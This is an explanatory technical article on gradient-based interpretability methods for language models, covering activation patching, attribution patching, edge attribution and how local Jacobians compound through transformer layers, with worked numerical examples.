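# Gradient-times-activation and local Jacobian methods for estimating component importance in language models

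## What it means for a component to be important

Gradient-times-activation and local Jacobian methods are interpretability techniques that estimate how much each part of a language model contributes to a behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. The direct way to measure this is to remove a part or replace its output, run the model again and see how the answer changes. The gradient methods estimate the results of all these experiments from the derivatives of a single run. Each estimate can be interpreted only in relation to the experiment it replaces, and that experiment involves many choices.

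### The parts of a transformer

The models in question are decoder-only transformers. They take a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and output a score for every token in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the architecture in terms of a residual stream: a running vector at each token position, which starts as the embedding of the token and to which every layer adds its output. A layer has two blocks, attention and a small feed-forward network known as an MLP (multilayer perceptron), so the stream after layer $l$ is

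$$x^{l} = x^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^{l} + \mathrm{MLP}^{l}.$$

After the last layer, the model rescales the vector at the final position and multiplies it by an "unembedding" matrix. This gives each vocabulary token a number called its logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Because the layers only add to the residual stream, the final vector is a sum of component outputs. If the rescaling factor is held fixed, each logit is therefore a sum of one contribution per component.

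An attention block consists of several heads, which carry information from one position to another. Each head computes a query vector at the current position, and a key and a value vector at that position and each earlier one. A softmax over the dot products of the query with the keys gives attention weights that add up to one. The head's output is the weighted sum of the values, mapped back to the width of the residual stream. The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix and applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, which gives the activations of its neurons. Each neuron then adds a fixed vector to the stream in proportion to its activation.

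A component can be a whole layer, a head, a head's query, key or value, or a single neuron. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that much of this research uses, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so it has 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks. Neurons are often poor units of meaning, so many researchers now score learned sparse features instead. To find these features, they train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of learned directions. Each direction is a feature, and only a few of the many features are active at once. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, cite successful examples with 10 to 20 active features at a token position where the MLP had 500 neurons.

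### Three test tasks

Most of the experiments use a few simple tasks, each with a clean prompt that elicits the behaviour and a matched corrupted prompt that differs in the detail of interest.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the indirect-object identification (IOI) task. The prompt is a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right continuation is Mary, the name that occurs only once. Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher score than the repeated one 99.3% of the time. A corrupted prompt may replace the second "John" with "Mary", which reverses the answer, or use three unrelated names, which leaves no right answer. Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 heads, including "name movers", which copy a name to the end of the sentence. The task is still in use,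 and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) applies sparse features to the IOI prompts that GPT-2 small gets wrong.

*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) introduced the greater-than task. Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model should give more probability to two-digit endings above 32. The paper measures performance as the total probability of the valid endings minus that of the invalid ones, and GPT-2 small averaged 81.7%. The corrupted prompt changes the start year to 1701. A component that normally promotes years after the start year then promotes years after 01, which pushes the model towards wrong answers. MLP blocks matter a great deal in this task, whereas the IOI work concentrated on attention heads.

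Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) studied factual completion in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, using prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle". They corrupted the prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. Later researchers more often swap the subject for another of the same length. For instance, Kramár and colleagues pair Barcelona and Spain with Beijing and China.

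### The metric

Importance needs a single number to be important for. This is the metric, $L$. Common choices are the log-probability of the right token (its negative is the loss used in training) and the logit difference, the right token's logit minus that of a chosen wrong one. They are closely related. The log-probability of token $w$ with logit $z_w$ is

$$\log p_w = z_w - \log \sum_{v} e^{z_v},$$

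and the second term is the same for every token, so it drops out when one log-probability is subtracted from another. A difference in logits is therefore also a difference in log-probabilities. The log-probability of one token by itself depends on all the other logits as well.

The choice of metric can change how components rank. Suppose Mary has probability 0.3, John 0.1 and all other tokens together 0.6. One component adds 2 to the logits of both names, as a head that detects "a name comes next" might, and another adds 1 to Mary's logit only. The first raises Mary's log-probability by 0.73 and the second by 0.58, so the first ranks higher. The ranking reverses if the metric is Mary's logit minus John's, which the first component leaves unchanged and the second raises by 1. Which ranking is right depends on whether the behaviour under study is naming somebody or naming the right person.

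Log-probability also saturates. Adding 2 to Mary's logit raises her log-probability by about 1.94 if she starts at 1%, but by only 0.04 if she starts at 95%. Plain probability has the further weakness that it cannot fall below zero. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) reports this problem with two IOI heads that reduce the model's preference for the right name. In one experiment, the right name's average probability started at 0.03, so it could barely fall, and the effect of one of the two heads could not be distinguished from ordinary variation. Both heads were detectable when the effect was measured by logit difference.

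The choice of metric affects both which components count as important and how good a gradient approximation looks. Where metrics disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust the logit difference most. They warn that if a model favours the wrong answer, an intervention that simply damages the model will push its output towards uniform, which also raises the difference. Kramár and colleagues report their main results in negative log-probability, and note that the logit difference might favour a gradient estimate because it is linear in the final logits.

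### Kinds of ablation

To ablate a component, a researcher replaces its output and lets the later layers compute from the altered stream. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, which is simple but somewhat arbitrary, since later layers may depend on the component's average output as a constant offset. Wang and colleagues found its results noisy. Mean ablation instead uses the component's average output over a set of reference prompts, which removes only what varies across those prompts. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, which preserved the grammatical information but removed the information about which name was repeated.

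Resample ablation writes in the component's activation from another prompt. When that prompt is a deliberately matched one, researchers call the procedure activation patching. If $n$ is the component and $n(x)$ its activation on prompt $x$, its effect is

$$I(n) = L\big(x_{\text{clean}} \mid n \leftarrow n(x_{\text{corrupted}})\big) - L(x_{\text{clean}}),$$

the metric after the replacement minus the metric before. Kramár and colleagues average this over many prompt pairs and take the absolute value as the component's contribution. A head that matters for one particular name and no other will then come out small.

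A patching result always depends on the difference between two prompts. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the prompt is "The Colosseum is in". Patching from a sentence about the Louvre locates components that process the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation locates those that process the language. A component with identical activations on both prompts has a patching effect of exactly zero, even if zero-ablating it would ruin the output, so the two methods can disagree without either being wrong.

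Patching can also be done in two directions. Noising puts corrupted activations into the clean run and shows which components are necessary to maintain the behaviour. Denoising puts clean activations into the corrupted run and shows which components are sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with a component C that depends on A and B. If C requires both, noising either one breaks the behaviour, but denoising only one doesn't restore it because the other is still corrupted. If C requires only one of them, denoising either one restores the behaviour, but noising A has no effect while B is intact, so A looks unimportant. Real models contain both arrangements. Wang and colleagues found "backup" heads that take over copying the name when the usual name movers are ablated, which is close to the second case.

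Finding that one component is sufficient for a behaviour does not show that earlier components were unimportant. A late component's clean activation already contains the results of the clean computation before it, so restoring that activation alone may bring back the whole behaviour.

### Direct, indirect and total effects

In a model with two blocks, A adds its output to the residual stream, then B takes its input from the stream and adds its own output. Because the metric depends on the final residual stream, A's output can affect the metric both directly and through B.

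McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, define three effects of changing A's output. The total effect is the change in the metric when B recomputes its output from the changed stream, as in an ordinary ablation. The direct effect is the change when B's output is held at its original value. The indirect effect is the change when A's own contribution stays as it was but B outputs what it would have output after the change to A. If A adds 4 to the metric and B always adds $-0.75$ times A's output, here $-3$, the sum is 1. Zero ablation of A then has a direct effect of $-4$, an indirect effect of $+3$ and a total effect of $-1$. The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in this linear example, but they need not when the blocks are nonlinear.

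Calculating the direct effect takes little compute, because it only requires multiplying a component's output by the unembedding matrix with the rescaling factor held fixed. But the direct effect is zero for every component before the last token position, since only attention in a later layer can carry that component's output to the end of the prompt. In a 7-billion-parameter model completing factual prompts, McGrath and colleagues found little correlation between the direct and total effects except in the late layers. The gradient methods are mostly meant to estimate the total effect.

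Terminology varies between papers. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) and Meng and colleagues use "indirect effect" for the part of a change in the *input* that reaches the output through the component. Meng and colleagues measure an effect under that name by restoring one activation in a corrupted run, but McGrath and colleagues would call this a total effect of the component.

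### Gradients, Jacobians and the backward pass

A derivative is the rate at which one quantity changes as another changes. A component's output is a list of numbers, and the gradient of the metric with respect to that output lists the metric's derivative for each number. For example, if the output is $(a_1, a_2)$ and the metric is $L = 3a_1 - a_2^2$, then the gradient at the point $(1, 2)$ is $(3, -4)$. Raising $a_2$ by 0.1 should therefore lower the metric by about 0.4, and the actual drop is 0.41. But the gradient only describes how the metric changes near that point. At the same rate, setting $a_2$ to zero would raise the metric by 8, while the actual increase is 4.

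When the later quantity is a list of numbers, such as the residual stream several layers on, the rates of change form a table called the Jacobian, with a row for each later number and a column for each earlier one. The gradient is a Jacobian with a single row. The Jacobian is local because its entries apply only to the activations of one run and would differ on another prompt.

A forward pass runs the model from tokens to logits. A backward pass starts from the metric and works towards the input, multiplying by the Jacobian of each step. At each layer it reuses the result already computed for the layers above, so a single backward pass gives the gradient of the metric at every component. Training uses the same computation to adjust the model's weights, but here the weights stay fixed.

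### What exhaustive ablation costs

Ablation requires a separate forward pass for each component on every prompt. This is manageable for the 156 attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small, and usually for whole layers in any model. It becomes difficult with small components and long prompts, because the same neuron at two token positions counts as two things to test. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron positions in Chinchilla 70B, a 70-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model, for a prompt of 1,024 tokens. At a thousand forward passes per second, testing them all would take about a month for one pair of prompts.

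Attribution patching, the gradient counterpart of activation patching, scores every neuron position using two forward passes and one backward pass. But an ablation usually changes an activation by a large amount, and the gradient only describes the effect of small changes around the starting value, so these scores may not match the results of ablating each position separately.

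## How a gradient becomes an importance score

An ablation changes a component's output from $a$ to $a + \delta$, where $\delta$ is the replacement minus the current value. If $\delta$ is small enough, the metric changes by roughly the gradient times $\delta$. The gradient scores for zero ablation, mean ablation and activation patching all use this approximation, each with a different $\delta$.

### The first-order estimate

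Let $L(a)$ be the metric as a function of this one output. The prompt and the activations before the component stay fixed, while the later layers recompute from whatever value $a$ takes. The true effect of the ablation is $L(a+\delta) - L(a)$, and a Taylor expansion turns it into a series:

$$L(a+\delta) - L(a) = g \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\, \delta + \dots, \qquad g = \frac{\partial L}{\partial a}.$$

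Here $g$ is the gradient at the current value of $a$, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as $a$ changes. The first-order estimate keeps only $g \cdot \delta$, the sum of the products of matching entries in $g$ and $\delta$.

The estimate improves as the replacement gets closer to the current value, because halving $\delta$ halves $g \cdot \delta$ but quarters the second-order term. It is exact when the metric is linear in $a$, as it is, for example, for the last MLP block if the metric is a logit difference and the final rescaling factor stays fixed. The gradient covers every path from the component to the output, including those through later layers, so $g \cdot \delta$ estimates the total effect.

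Suppose a component outputs $a = (2, -1)$ and the gradient there is $g = (0.5, 0.3)$. The component's average output over a set of reference prompts is $\bar a = (1, 0)$, and its output on the corrupted prompt is $a' = (1.5, 1)$.

| Replacement | $\delta$ | Value of $\delta$ | Estimated change in the metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $-a$ | $(-2, 1)$ | $-1.0 + 0.3 = -0.7$ |
| Mean | $\bar a - a$ | $(-1, 1)$ | $-0.5 + 0.3 = -0.2$ |
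| Corrupted prompt | $a' - a$ | $(-0.5, 2)$ | $-0.25 + 0.6 = +0.35$ |

If the metric is the logit difference in favor of the right answer, zero ablation should lower it by 0.7, which makes the component look helpful, but patching should raise it by 0.35, which makes the same component look harmful. The gradient is the same in both cases, but patching raises the activation's second entry by 2, and the resulting increase in the metric outweighs the decrease from the first entry.

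Gradient times activation, $g \cdot a$, is the zero-ablation estimate with the sign reversed, or 0.7 in the example. Like zero ablation, it depends on where zero lies in activation space. Suppose we change the model so that the component adds an extra constant vector $c$ to the residual stream and the next operation subtracts it. The model's answers stay the same, and so does the patching estimate, because $c$ cancels in $a' - a$. But gradient times activation changes by $g \cdot c$.

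A linear estimate also can't distinguish mean ablation from repeated patching, because averaging the estimates for patches from many prompts gives $g \cdot (\bar a - a)$, the mean-ablation estimate. The measured effects can differ, since a nonlinear layer may respond quite differently to the average activation than to the individual ones.

### Why the size of the gradient is not enough

A simpler score is the gradient's length, or norm. In the example this is $\sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.3^2} \approx 0.58$. The norm is the fastest rate at which the metric can change per unit of movement in $a$, so it measures sensitivity. It does not depend on $\delta$, so it is 0.58 for all three replacements.

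Suppose a second component has gradient $(5, 3)$ and output $(0.02, -0.01)$. Its gradient norm is ten times the first component's, but zeroing it should change the metric by only $-0.07$, a tenth of the effect of zeroing the first component, because its output is already close to zero. The direction of the change also matters. Moving the first component's output by $(3, -5)$ would be a large change, but its estimated effect on the metric is $1.5 - 1.5 = 0$.

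The norm also depends on the scale of the activations, which can be arbitrary. If we double the weights that produce a head's value vectors and halve the weights that map them back to the residual stream, the model computes the same function, but the value vectors are twice as long and their gradients half as long. Ranking by gradient norm would therefore place them lower, although their role is the same. The dot products of the gradient with the activation and with the activation difference don't change.

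### The same score from a mask

Gradient times activation also follows from a different construction. Multiply the component's output by a number $\xi$, called a mask, which is 1 in the normal model and 0 when the component is absent. By the chain rule,

$$\left.\frac{d}{d\xi} L(\xi a)\right|_{\xi = 1} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial a} \cdot a = g \cdot a.$$

In the example the derivative is 0.7. Removing the component lowers $\xi$ from 1 to 0, so the estimated effect is $-0.7$, the same as before.

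Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, used this construction to score attention heads in a translation model and in BERT, an early Google language model. Their score for head $h$ is

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x \left| \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h} \right| = \mathbb{E}_x \left| \mathrm{Att}_h(x)^{\top} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial\, \mathrm{Att}_h(x)} \right|,$$

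where $\mathrm{Att}_h(x)$ is the head's output on example $x$, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over examples. A single mask covers the head at every token position, so its derivative adds up the dot products from all positions. In their ablation experiments the mask was always exactly 0 or 1, and only the score treats it as a continuous quantity.

A mask can also produce the patching estimate. If the mask $t$ sets the output to $a + t(a' - a)$, where $a$ is the current value and $a'$ is the replacement, the derivative with respect to $t$ at $t = 0$ is $g \cdot (a' - a)$.

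### The procedure

Attribution patching starts from a clean and a corrupted prompt of the same length, so that each token position in one has a counterpart in the other. The steps are:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store every component's output at every position.
2. Run it on the clean prompt and store the same outputs.
3. Compute the metric from the clean logits and run one backward pass, storing the gradient at each component's output.
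4. For each component, subtract the clean output from the corrupted one, multiply by the gradient entry by entry, and add up the products.

In pseudocode:

```
corrupt = forward(model, corrupted_prompt)    # stores activations
clean   = forward(model, clean_prompt)        # stores activations
grad    = backward(metric(clean.logits))      # gradient at each activation

for c in components:
    delta    = corrupt[c] - clean[c]
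    score[c] = sum(delta * grad[c])           # over positions and entries
```

For zero ablation, `delta` is `-clean[c]` and the corrupted run is unnecessary. For mean ablation, the model processes the reference prompts once in advance.

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, the post that introduced the method, estimates how much compute it saves on GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 heads. Patching each head separately at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, and attribution patching as a whole takes about as much as four, which is about 30,000 times less than patching each head separately. Nanda admits that the comparison is somewhat unfair, since a researcher could first patch each head at all positions together and then examine only the important heads position by position.

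Nanda and Kramár et al. both recommend using the scores to decide which components to test with real activation patching, starting with the highest. Overestimating a component then leads to one unnecessary forward pass, but a badly underestimated component may never be tested.

### Which run supplies the gradient

The pseudocode takes the gradient from the clean run, as Kramár and colleagues do. It therefore estimates noising, in which a corrupted activation enters a clean run. Nanda estimates denoising, so the gradient comes from the corrupted run and the difference has the opposite sign:

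$$\text{noising: } (a_{\text{corr}} - a_{\text{clean}}) \cdot g_{\text{clean}}, \qquad \text{denoising: } (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corr}}) \cdot g_{\text{corr}}.$$

If the metric were linear in all the activations, the gradient would be the same in both runs and the two estimates would differ only in sign. Otherwise, their sizes can also be very different. Suppose a component outputs a single number $a$, which is 3 on the clean prompt and 1 on the corrupted one, and the metric is $L = a^2$. The gradient is $2a$, so the noising estimate is $-2 \times 6 = -12$ and the denoising estimate is $2 \times 2 = 4$. The true changes are $-8$ and $+8$. In a real model, the true effects usually differ in size as well, because the other components have clean activations in the noising experiment and corrupted activations in the denoising one.

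The choice of run also restricts the choice of metric. ACDC, a method for finding circuits, measures the effect of an ablation with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the ablated model's output probabilities are from the original ones. This divergence is zero before any ablation and can never be negative, so the clean run is at a minimum, where the gradient is zero. Every component would therefore get a score of zero, however large its measured effect. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) avoids this problem by using metrics specific to each task, such as the logit difference. Taking the gradient from the corrupted run would also avoid it, provided that the model's output on that prompt differs from the clean output.

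### Combining scores over prompts, positions and layers

A score from one pair of prompts reflects the particular names or dates in them, so researchers usually average over many pairs. They can take the absolute value before or after averaging. If a component scores $+1$ on half of the pairs and $-1$ on the other half, averaging first gives 0, and taking absolute values first gives 1.

Michel and colleagues found it crucial to take the absolute value of each example's score before averaging, and Syed and colleagues do the same for each pair of prompts. Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value after averaging when they measure effects by patching, but before averaging in their gradient estimate, because scores with opposite signs could otherwise cancel and make an important component look unimportant. However, taking absolute values first can overstate the importance of a component whose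 estimates are noisy. If a component has no effect but each estimate is equally likely to be $+0.1$ or $-0.1$, the signed average approaches zero as the number of prompts grows, while the average absolute value stays at 0.1.

Taking absolute values prompt by prompt requires no extra computation. Each prompt in a batch has its own activations, so a single backward pass from the summed metric gives a separate gradient for each prompt. The gradient with respect to a mask shared by the whole batch would give only the signed sum over prompts.

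Scores sometimes cancel because the prompts show different behaviours. *Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) studied why language models report high confidence in wrong answers. The clean prompt contained the model's own wrong answer and a question about how confident the model was. The corrupted prompt contained the correct answer instead. The metric was the average logit of several high confidence ratings minus that of several low ones. Substituting the correct answer lowered the model's confidence on some questions and raised it on others. The researchers kept the signs when averaging, but used only the questions on which confidence fell sharply. When they scored the questions on which it rose, none of the ten highest-ranked components were among the original ten. Taking absolute values over all the questions would have prevented the cancellation, but would also have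 merged two different sets of components into one ranking.

Another option is to rank the components separately for each prompt and count how often each one ranks near the top. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, did this for 1,000 examples of each of six tasks, using scores that average the gradient along a path between the prompts. They selected the top 10% of components on each example and kept those selected on at least half of the examples. The kept components made up a median of 88.6% of an example's top 10% when the components were heads and whole MLP blocks, but 3.9% when they were individual MLP neurons. A ranking of neurons averaged over many prompts may therefore describe few of those prompts.

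The signed sum of a head's scores over all positions is the first-order estimate of the effect of replacing its output at all of them at once. If a head scores $+0.5$ at the repeated name and $-0.4$ at the end of the sentence, the estimate for replacing its output at both is $+0.1$. A researcher who wants to know where the head acts should keep the scores for each position separate, as Kramár and colleagues do.

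The scores of components in the same layer add up in the same way. Nanda points out that an attention block's score is the sum of its heads' scores, and an MLP block's score is the sum of its neurons' scores. But scores from different layers do not add up this way. If a head in layer 7 affects the output partly by changing the input of a head in layer 8, the layer 7 head's score includes that path. When a researcher patches both heads, the layer 8 head's output takes its replacement value regardless of what the layer 7 head does, so the path no longer exists, but the sum of the two scores still counts it.

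Michel and colleagues also normalise by layer, dividing each head's score by the square root of the sum of squared scores in its layer. In a layer with two heads, scores of 3 and 4 become 0.6 and 0.8, and so do scores of 0.03 and 0.04. This makes heads comparable across layers when one layer's scores are all larger for reasons unrelated to importance. But the normalised scores no longer estimate a change in the metric, and they hide any real difference in importance between layers.

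### Scores for edges

A component's score does not show which later components use its output. For this, researchers score edges. To patch the edge from a sender $u$ to a receiver $v$, one changes the input of $v$ as if $u$ had produced its corrupted output, while every other component still receives the clean output of $u$. Syed and colleagues call the gradient version edge attribution patching, often shortened to EAP. The score is

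$$s(u \to v) = (u_{\text{corr}} - u_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial\, \mathrm{in}_v},$$

the sender's activation difference times the gradient at the receiver's input.

One backward pass is enough for all the edges because the input of $v$ is a sum of the outputs of earlier components. Adding a small vector to the sum has the same effect whichever component it comes from, so the gradient at $v$'s input applies to every sender. A head has three such inputs, one each for its query, key and value. The gradient must include only effects that pass through $v$, not those that bypass it through the residual stream. *Wired for Overconfidence* counts 527,743 edges in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, so testing them one at a time would be slow even for a model with 3 billion parameters.

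In the earlier example, the component's activation difference was $(-0.5, 2)$ and its gradient was $(0.5, 0.3)$. Suppose its output enters one later MLP block, where the input gradient is $(0.2, -0.1)$, and also reaches the final logits directly, where the gradient is $(0.3, 0.4)$. The edge scores are $-0.3$ and $0.65$. The two gradients add up to the component's own gradient, so the edge scores add up to its score of 0.35.

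This no longer works once the edge scores lose their signs. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes scoring a component by summing the absolute scores of all the edges connected to it. The two outgoing edges here would give 0.95, and including the incoming edges changes the score again. If the signs are kept, the incoming edges estimate the effect of replacing the component's whole input, and the outgoing edges estimate the effect of replacing its output. If the component is linear, these are the same effect, so adding them counts it twice.

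Several papers from 2026 define edge attribution patching without the activation difference. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes it as the dot product of an edge's activation with the gradient of the loss, and says it requires one forward pass and one backward pass. *Wired for Overconfidence* and *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) give the same formula for the basic method. This score is gradient times activation, which relates to zero ablation and uses no corrupted prompt. It can therefore disagree with the activation-difference version as completely as zero ablation can disagree with patching, for instance on an edge that has the same activation on the clean and corrupted prompts.

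In the two papers by Zhao and colleagues, this affects only the description of the basic method, because the path-averaged version they use in their experiments includes the difference. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding circuits, also defines the basic score as an estimate of patching from the clean to the corrupted activation. The name alone does not identify the ablation, so comparing results from different papers requires checking the formula and the code.

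### From pruning to interpretability

These scores began as a way to make neural networks smaller. In *Skeletonization* (1988), Mozer and Smolensky sought to remove the least useful input and hidden units from small networks. They defined a unit's relevance as the error without it minus the error with it. Measuring this directly requires a separate pass through the training data for each unit. They instead attached a coefficient to each unit, equivalent to the mask $\xi$, and estimated relevance as minus the derivative of the error with respect to that coefficient, evaluated at 1. Because the derivative fluctuated a great deal during training, they used a running average, with a weight of 0.8 on the previous average and 0.2 on the new value.

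They also found that squared error, the usual training loss, was a poor metric for relevance. In one test, a network had a hidden unit for a rule that covered 15 of 16 cases and another for the single exception. With squared error, the exception unit scored 0.033 and the rule unit 0.029. The derivative of squared error is proportional to the remaining error, so the 15 ordinary cases, which the network had already learned well, contributed almost nothing to the scores. With absolute error, the rule unit scored 1.49 and the exception unit 0.17. KL divergence has the same problem in a more extreme form, because its gradient at the clean run is exactly zero.

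*Optimal Brain Damage* (Le Cun, Denker and Solla, 1990) scores individual weights instead of units. Once training reaches a minimum of the error, the gradient with respect to the weights is zero, so the first-order term disappears. The score for weight $u_k$ is therefore the second-order term, $\tfrac{1}{2} h_{kk} u_k^2$, where $h_{kk}$ is the second derivative of the error with respect to that weight. To keep the computation manageable, the method ignores second derivatives that involve two different weights. *Second order derivatives for network pruning* (Hassibi and Stork, 1992) includes them.

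Multiplying a head's output by $\xi$ has the same effect as multiplying its output weights by $\xi$, so at a minimum of the training loss, the mask derivative must average to zero over the training data, whether or not the head is useful. A first-order score can still work for a trained model's heads because the derivative is generally not zero on individual examples, and taking the absolute value for each example preserves this information. This helps to explain why Michel and colleagues found the absolute value so important. The signed average can still be informative for a quantity that training did not minimise, such as a logit difference on a set of IOI prompts.

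Molchanov and colleagues (2017) applied a first-order score to feature maps, the grids of activations that each learned filter produces in an image-recognition network. Michel and colleagues describe their score for attention heads as equivalent to Molchanov's, and they took the normalisation by layer from the same work. Both groups used the training loss as the metric and wanted to find parts to remove. Nanda, who began the work on attribution patching at Anthropic, replaced the activation with the difference in activation between two matched prompts, and the loss with a metric for one behaviour. The score could then help locate the parts of a language model responsible for that behaviour, including individual neurons at individual token positions.

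## How the local Jacobian is built up through the layers

The gradient at a component depends on every later block that the component's output can affect. The chain rule writes this dependence as a product of Jacobians, one for each later block. The product shows how direct and indirect effects combine, why gradients can grow or shrink with depth, and which operations in the model make a linear estimate unreliable.

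### A product of Jacobians

Number the attention and MLP blocks from 1 to $N$ in the order in which they run, and let $x_k$ be the residual stream after block $k$, at all token positions together. Each block adds its output to the stream, so

$$x_k = x_{k-1} + f_k(x_{k-1}), \qquad \frac{\partial x_k}{\partial x_{k-1}} = I + J_k, \qquad J_k = \frac{\partial f_k}{\partial x_{k-1}}.$$

The identity matrix $I$ represents the residual stream bypassing the block unchanged, and $J_k$ describes how the block's output responds to a small change in its input. *Gradient Heterogeneity Complements Hessian Heterogeneity in Transformer Optimization* (2025) writes the Jacobian of a full transformer layer as a product of two factors of the form $I + J_k$, one for attention and one for the MLP.

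If $g_N$ is the gradient of the metric at the final stream, the gradient at the output of block $l$ is

$$g_l^{\top} = g_N^{\top}\,(I + J_N)(I + J_{N-1})\cdots(I + J_{l+1}).$$

The backward pass evaluates this product from left to right, so each step multiplies a vector by a matrix. It never has to write out the matrices, each of which would have about 17 million entries per block for a single token position in a stream 4,096 numbers wide.

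All heads in one attention block add their outputs to the stream at the same point, so at a given token position they share the gradient $g_l$, and their scores differ only because their outputs do.

### Paths through the later blocks

With two later blocks, multiplying out the brackets gives four terms:

$$(I + J_2)(I + J_1) = I + J_1 + J_2 + J_2 J_1.$$

Each term corresponds to a path from the component to the output. The identity term corresponds to the direct path, which skips both blocks. The other paths pass through the first block, the second block, or both, and their terms together make up the indirect effect.

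In the earlier example from McGrath and colleagues, block A adds 4 to the metric and block B adds $-0.75$ times A's output. B's Jacobian is therefore $-0.75$, and the product is $1 - 0.75 = 0.25$. Gradient times activation for A is $4 \times 0.25 = 1$, which is the sum of 4 from the direct path and $-3$ from the path through B. When paths have opposite signs, a small error in one can greatly change the total.

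For components before the last token position, $g_N$ is zero, so the identity term contributes nothing to their scores.

Ferrando and colleagues give a similar expansion for a simplified two-layer model without MLPs or normalisation, in which each head multiplies the stream by a fixed matrix. The expansion splits that model's output exactly into contributions from each path, but in a full transformer it splits only the response to a small change, because the Jacobians depend on the current activations.

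The number of paths doubles with each later block, so 30 blocks give about a billion. Most pass through many blocks, and they can matter even when each block's response is small. In *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability*, Emadi (2026) splits the product into the identity, the sum of single-block terms and a remainder containing all longer paths, and stresses that the remainder need not be small in a deep model.

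### How depth changes the size of the gradient

If each of 30 later blocks adds 5% to the gradient in the same direction, the gradient grows by a factor of $1.05^{30} \approx 4.3$. The direct path contributes 1, the 30 paths through a single block contribute 1.5, and the paths through two or more blocks contribute the remaining 1.8.

If the blocks instead alternately add and subtract 5%, the factor is $(1.05 \times 0.95)^{15} \approx 0.96$. Emadi uses this kind of alternating chain to show that the identity term doesn't guarantee a large gradient, since the other terms can cancel part of it. If each block adds 5% at a right angle to the existing gradient, the gradient's length grows by only about 4% over 30 blocks.

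The size of the residual stream also affects gradients. Most current models are pre-norm, meaning each block rescales its input to a standard size before using it. The stream itself is not rescaled and tends to grow as blocks add to it. *SiameseNorm* (2026) describes how this dilutes the relative contribution of deeper blocks. Adding a vector of length 1 changes a short early stream proportionally more than a long late one, so gradients at early blocks can be larger simply because the stream is shorter there.

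Comparing raw gradient norms across layers can mislead. An early component can have a larger gradient than a late one but a smaller effect if it writes a much shorter output vector. Gradient norms also can't distinguish heads in the same block, since those heads share a gradient.

Multiplying by the activation or the activation difference corrects for the length of the output but not for changes in the later Jacobians. If the ablation made each of the 30 blocks add 6% instead of 5%, the factor would be 5.7 instead of 4.3. Small errors in the same direction can therefore compound, and early components have more blocks after them in which this can happen.

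### Jacobians in trained models

In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed the Jacobians of whole layers in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B on 1,000 text samples. They divided the size of the learned part, $J_k$, by the size of the full layer Jacobian, $I + J_k$, measuring size as the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In Llama, this ratio fell from 0.96 in the early layers to 0.52 in the late ones. The learned part is therefore a substantial correction to the identity, especially in the early layers, and the 5% in the example above is only an illustration.

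They also tested whether the directions that one layer amplifies most are the ones the next layer responds to most. In Llama, the overlap was about what randomly chosen directions would give, so it is unlikely that signals generally grow steadily in one direction from layer to layer. In the trained OLMo model, the overlap was about twice the random level, which is still weak.

The product of many layers concentrates on a few directions. Fernando and Guitchounts measured this with the effective rank, which counts roughly how many independent directions carry most of a matrix's strength. In Llama, it was about 436 for the last layer alone and 6.7 for the product of all 32 layers, out of a possible 4,096. Training produces most of this concentration. In OLMo, the effective rank of the full product was about 326 before training and 42 afterwards. A component near the input could therefore write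 a large vector but have a small gradient score, if most of that vector lies in directions that the later layers suppress.

For these measurements, the researchers ran each layer on a single token's activation in isolation, so attention had only one position to attend to. The Jacobians therefore omit paths between positions and the effects of changing a query or a key, both of which a real backward pass includes.

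The identity path also depends on where the model applies normalisation. Early transformers, including BERT, were post-norm, meaning they normalised the stream after adding each block's output. The Jacobian of a block is then $J_{\text{norm}}(I + J_k)$, so even the path that skips the block passes through the normalisation. *KiteNorm* (2026) shows that normalisation can stretch a gradient by a factor of at most its learned scale divided by the standard deviation of its input. If the standard deviation is large in many layers, the gradient can shrink towards zero with depth.

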